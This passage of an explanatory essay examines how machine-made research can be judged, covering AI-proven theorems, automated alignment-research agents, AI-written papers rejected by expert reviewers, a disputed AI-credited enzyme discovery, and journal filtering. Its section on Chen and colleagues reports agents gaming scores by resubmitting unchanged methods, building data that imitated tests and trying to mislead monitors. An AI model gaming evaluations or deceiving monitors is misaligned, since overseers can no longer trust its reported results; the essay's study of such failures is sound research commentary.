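A better test would measure what readers can do after reading an explanation. Researchers could randomly give number theorists either a machine's explanation of a proof or a human expert's. They could then ask both groups to identify the assumptions the argument needs, show where it fails if one is removed, and use the method to prove a related result. Lean could check the new proofs. If the two groups did equally well across explanations of several results, that would be good evidence that machines can at least explain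 proofs.

Mathematics might also progress without people first understanding the earlier results. Four other papers in OpenAI's October release already cite the result about zeros above 7/8, so the model was building on a theorem that people had barely begun to study. If this continues, mathematics could keep growing while fewer people understand it, much as Lem expected of science in general.

Mathematicians may soon be able to compare two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had released a draft explanation of the methods in Alpöge's proof by 22 November. Mathematicians are also working through a draft proof of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, according to Understanding AI. If Masullo's proof is correct too, they can compare how long each proof takes to understand and which gives them more ideas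 to use elsewhere.

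## Judging machine-made research that no proof checker can test

Several programs confirmed Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone understood it, but no program can do the same for the hip trial or for an essay arguing that hospitals should pay for exercise classes. Without a proof checker, how much a judge can establish depends on what feedback the work allows.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how people could tell whether machines were doing good alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, they mainly check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. In conceptual research, such as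 philosophy or predictions about the distant future, they can only think about and discuss an argument, and no result arrives in time to settle who was right.

Carlsmith separates conceptual research from normal science by how people evaluate the work, not by how much insight it takes to produce. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he does not class it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. He counts mathematics as normal science because people have long been fairly good at checking it.

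| Feedback | What a judge can check | Cost of checking | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measured score | Whether the score improves on tests the producer hasn't seen | Often minutes or hours of computing | Whether the score measures what people care about |
| An experiment | Whether the design suits the question and the result recurs | An expert's time, plus anything from an hour of computing to months of new data | Whether the result holds elsewhere, and why |
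| Argument only | Whether the steps follow and the author has answered obvious objections | Hours of reading by several people | Whether the conclusion is true |

### Research with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, to correct faults in smaller models. They chose ten faults:

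- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief
- complying with a harmful request in disguise
- following instructions hidden in a document
- taking harmful or covert actions to gain power
- stating known falsehoods under pressure
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- letting a person's demographic group affect the content
- revealing private information
- exploiting a stand-in for a goal instead of doing what the user wants
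- answering confidently when uncertain

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the following steps:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results. It chooses a training method and writes a short paper describing it.
2. Monitoring models compare the paper with the agent's code. They reject the method if the two differ in any important way, or if the code breaks a rule, for example by using test questions for training.
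3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program gives the trained model three to five tests of the fault. The agents know the names of the tests but never see the questions. The program also disqualifies any method that significantly reduces the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

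(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has therefore closed half the gap. The program combines the test scores with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of the product of their scores. An agent that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on the third scores zero overall, although the ordinary average would be 53%. This stops agents from neglecting a difficult test.

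Chen and colleagues did not tell the agents about one further test. The top-ranked method for each of the ten faults improved on the untrained model in this test. The researchers then used the test to choose which of the leading methods to examine further. They tried the chosen methods on models up to 4.7 times as large and with Petri, a program that holds simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained model did better in Petri for almost every fault, and these results are the best evidence of real improvement because nobody had used Petri to select the methods. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their gains did not carry over to other tests.

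#### Twenty-eight human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities.

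The paper does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could see each result and revise. The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. With a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the top method would appear about 5 points better than it was. The real inflation is probably smaller because the methods differed in quality. The researchers had only about four ideas per fault, so luck inflated their result less.

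The costs differ so much that a fair contest may not matter. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in language-model fees, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960, or $6.40 for each of 150 methods, not counting the processors. One idea that took a researcher eight hours would cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find.

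The team confirmed cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and one such attempt ranked in the top three for the fault it addressed. Other agents made training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the monitors. Claude Opus 4.8 decided which suspected cases were real, so the count would exclude kinds of cheating that this model tends to miss.

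Anyone with the code can repeat one of these experiments in about an hour, but it is harder to show that the tests measure the behaviour people care about. In another trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Because the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, the result is weaker evidence about how the model would behave in other situations.

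### Research with an experiment and a paper

Most research questions don't come with a score, so developers have tested their systems by submitting papers to peer review. In 2025 the company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist-v2, a system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that three of its papers went to reviewers at an ICLR workshop, a small meeting attached to the main conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, although people helped to prepare the manuscript and reply to reviewers.

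These results show that a machine-made paper can pass review, but not how often. One success in three attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. A developer could also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would have an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

#### Asking the people who know the question best

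Kirgis and colleagues tried a more demanding test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent that had no access to the original authors' work. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has received data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for language-model fees, and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

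They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running experiments for hundreds of hours of processor time and repairing computers that kept crashing. People intervened only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and request clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

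The reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and the conclusions. The first agent tested a small set of personality traits that it seemed to have picked by hand. The second tried a few warning signals, found that none worked and concluded that no signal of that type could, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both papers were hard to read, and the conference would have rejected them without review because they were too long.

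The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first ones, but gave up on them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both spent less than half their money. Machine reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

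The machine reviewer built into the agents' own system never recommended acceptance. This is weak evidence of good judgement because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

They repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. This agent found a real dataset of the right type, whereas the first had relied mainly on artificial ones, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing. The evidence is still thin because it covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team plans further tests with newer models, which may do better.

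Chen and colleagues' agents ran on the same model as Kirgis and colleagues' agents, Claude Opus 4.8, and beat human ideas. The clearest difference is that Chen and colleagues' agents could use a score to see which attempts were worth pursuing. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves whether a failed test meant the idea was bad or the test was too weak.

Judging the two papers also took a lot of work. Confirming the calculations was fairly easy because an agent supplied a script that reproduced its results. But deciding whether the experiments answered the question required experts who had already worked on it for months, and each review took days. Few journals could find such referees for every submission.

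### Whose discovery is it?

Repeating an experiment can't show whether its result is new. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that agents running on Claude had found a previously unknown system, which it called ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. The agents were looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed short, repeated pieces of DNA next to the gene for an enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

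A biologist can check that the repeats exist by looking up the sequences. Nobody yet knows what the repeats do, and finding out requires laboratory work. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results are very interesting but don't demonstrate gene editing.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he had also shared drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished manuscript with Claude while using it for his work. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its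 biologists could not see those transcripts, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

Both sides could be telling the truth, because a search of the literature can show that a finding was unpublished but not that nobody had made it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, supports Mestre's claim to have found it first and says they have discussed the system for years. Anthropic accepts that the enzyme was already known, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, but claims to have discovered the repeats beside it. Mestre says his group had found those too, more than a year earlier.

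Whether Claude found them independently is a separate question, and NDTV reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Mestre was struck that both groups used data from the same 2022 experiment, which recorded the RNA that the viruses produce in an infected microbe. That is weak evidence of copying, because anyone testing whether the viruses make RNA from the repeats would need such data, and there may be few experiments that provide it. Mestre acknowledges that it could be a coincidence.

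Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts. A full record of the agents' work would show which clues led to the repeats, but not whether something in the training data had made Claude more likely to notice them. Someone would have to search the training data to find that out, and outsiders can't. Mestre has decided to stop using Claude for his projects.

### When there is only an argument

Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI makes articles sound better "but the underlying argument isn't quite there". She can find this out only by reading them. In a field like hers, several referees may spend hours on a paper and still disagree, and no experiment can show who is right.

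Carlsmith thinks people have a much weaker record of judging this kind of work than of judging science. He notes that philosophers often agree on which papers are good but disagree on the answers. A favourable review of a philosophy paper is therefore better evidence that the author argued skilfully than that the conclusion is true.

He is still fairly hopeful. He proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to find better ways of judging arguments. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of machine assistance help readers find them.

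Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticise plans of this type in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that machines could produce a convincing but wrong case that a new AI system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. Experimental work involves judgement too, and machines may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being examined that it was taking a test.

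Their second concern is how to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 6 in a million. But suppose all ten share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong if it is. Then the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Papers by copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions.

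Science usually corrects such errors over time. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, then abandoned the idea when experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can't rely on this when deciding whether to release a dangerous AI system, because the harm might come first. In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* at the discussion site LessWrong, a reader similarly objects that alignment research may be inherently harder to automate than work on making AI more capable, because developers can eventually measure progress in capability by revenue but have only fallible human judgement for assessing alignment.

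Carlsmith accepts that someone would have to combine the evidence into an overall judgement of safety, and that this would be partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments much like his. The two sides disagree about how much confidence the results would justify, because a method that works where researchers know the answer might not work where nobody does. Carlsmith's plan would probably improve people's judgement, but his critics are right that success in string theory would be only indirect evidence about the safety of a new AI system.

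### What cheap papers do to an unchanged filter

A journal's approvals can become less reliable even if its referees judge papers as well as before. Suppose a referee approves 90% of sound papers and 10% of unsound ones. If 300 of 1,000 submissions are sound, she approves 270 sound papers and 70 unsound ones, so about 79% of the papers she approves are sound.

If papers become easy to produce, the same 300 sound ones might arrive among 30,000, making only 1% of submissions sound. The judge again passes 270 of them, but she also passes 2,970 unsound papers, and her precision falls to 8%. To restore it to 79%, she would have to pass only about one in 424 unsound papers instead of one in ten, while reading 30 times as many papers.

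Three judges who all had to approve each paper would do better. If each was as accurate as the first and their mistakes were independent, they would pass about 219 sound papers and 30 unsound ones, a precision of 88%. But the journal would reject more than a quarter of the sound papers, and machine reviewers' mistakes are not independent.

Precision falls in this example only because the extra papers are mostly unsound. If machines made sound papers as easily as unsound ones, there would be more to read, but the approved papers would be no less reliable. Ma doubts that better models will be enough. Even when the best systems are reliable, paper mills (businesses that sell papers to people who want publications) can use worse ones, as long as the papers look plausible enough to pass.

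#### Choosing the best of many attempts

Authors who can consult the judge before submitting could generate many drafts and keep the one with the highest score. This would select for anything that raises the score, including the judge's mistakes. Scoring the winning draft several more times would mostly remove chance errors, but not consistent ones, such as overlooking a certain type of flaw.

Suppose that one draft in 10,000 is excellent, and one in 1,000 contains a flaw that the judge mistakes for excellence. A single draft will rarely be either, but an author who generates 10,000 should expect about eleven to get top marks, ten of them flawed, even without cheating. Bowkis and colleagues expect training to have the same effect, because a model rewarded for work that people approve of will tend to keep the mistakes that people don't notice.

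A second judge who overlooks different flaws would catch many of the ten. This works only while the author can't also consult the second judge, so Chen and colleagues hid one test from their agents. Wang and colleagues warn that machine reviewers can look more reliable in tests on a fixed set of papers than they will be once authors can query them and adapt.

### Making authors pay for the checking

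Under Ma's proposal, authors would submit a blueprint, an outline of claims and evidence, with each paper, which would shift some of the work of verification to them. If a blueprint took an author five hours and saved each reader one, three referees would save less time than the author spent, but twenty readers would bring a net saving of 15 hours.

Ma has built a prototype and acknowledges that dividing up an argument takes expertise. The proposal is meant to help readers judge whether a result is valid, not whether it is new or important. It may also burden careless authors less than it seems to, because a language model could write both the paper and the blueprint. An accurate machine-written blueprint would still help readers, but requiring one would not discourage anyone from submitting.

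Journals could also require data, code and a log of every attempt. The log matters more for machine-made research than for most human work. A result that was the best of 150 attempts deserves less confidence than the same result from a single planned test, and readers may not be able to tell from the finished paper which it was. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also had to describe each method before seeing its result, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. But logs can be too long for anyone to read, and authors could leave out failed attempts unless someone else kept the record.

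#### Checking a random sample

A journal that can't check every paper thoroughly could check a random sample. If the judge in the earlier example examined 5% of her 3,240 approved papers in depth, or 162 papers, she would find about 92% of them unsound, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. This would show her that her filter had stopped working, though most of the unsound papers would remain in the journal.

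Random checks also have the greatest effect on people who submit the most papers. If each paper has a 5% chance of being checked, an author who submits one unsound paper will probably escape, but an author who submits 20 has a 64% chance of having at least one checked. To deter someone from submitting a single unsound paper, the penalty would have to be more than 19 times the benefit of publishing it, even if the check always found the problem. Such a severe penalty would be unfair to authors who had made honest mistakes, so the journal would also have to distinguish mistakes from carelessness or fraud.

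#### Limiting how much people submit

The simplest way to protect referees is to accept fewer submissions. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, announced that it would limit each lead researcher to six grant applications a year. Some researchers had submitted more than 40 in a single round. In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section began accepting review articles and position papers (which argue for a point of view) only if they had already passed peer review elsewhere. Ma explains that language models had made papers without new results quick and easy to write.

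There is little evidence yet of what such limits achieve. Wang and colleagues caution that a venue adopting a rule doesn't show that the rule deters anyone, does more good than harm or spreads the burden fairly. The arXiv rule shifts checking to journals and conferences, whose referees are already short of time. Researchers could evade a personal limit by submitting through colleagues.

Critics object that submission limits exclude good work along with bad. How much good work they exclude depends on who is submitting. Suppose 100 authors write three papers each, of which 80% are sound, and ten others write 100 papers each, of which 5% are sound. Of the 1,300 papers, 290 (22%) are sound. A limit of three papers per author would reduce the total to 330. If the ten prolific authors chose their three at random, about 73% of submissions would be sound, but the limit would exclude about 48 of the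 290 sound papers. If those authors could tell which of their papers were sound and submitted those, the share would rise to 82% and the loss would fall to 20.

That trade-off may suit an overworked journal, but it would get worse if prolific authors began producing mostly sound work. Under arXiv's newer limit of two papers a month, one person would need 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers, although many of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Exempting formally checked proofs would help in that case, but it wouldn't help a laboratory that had run hundreds of good experiments, because a referee would still need days to judge each one.
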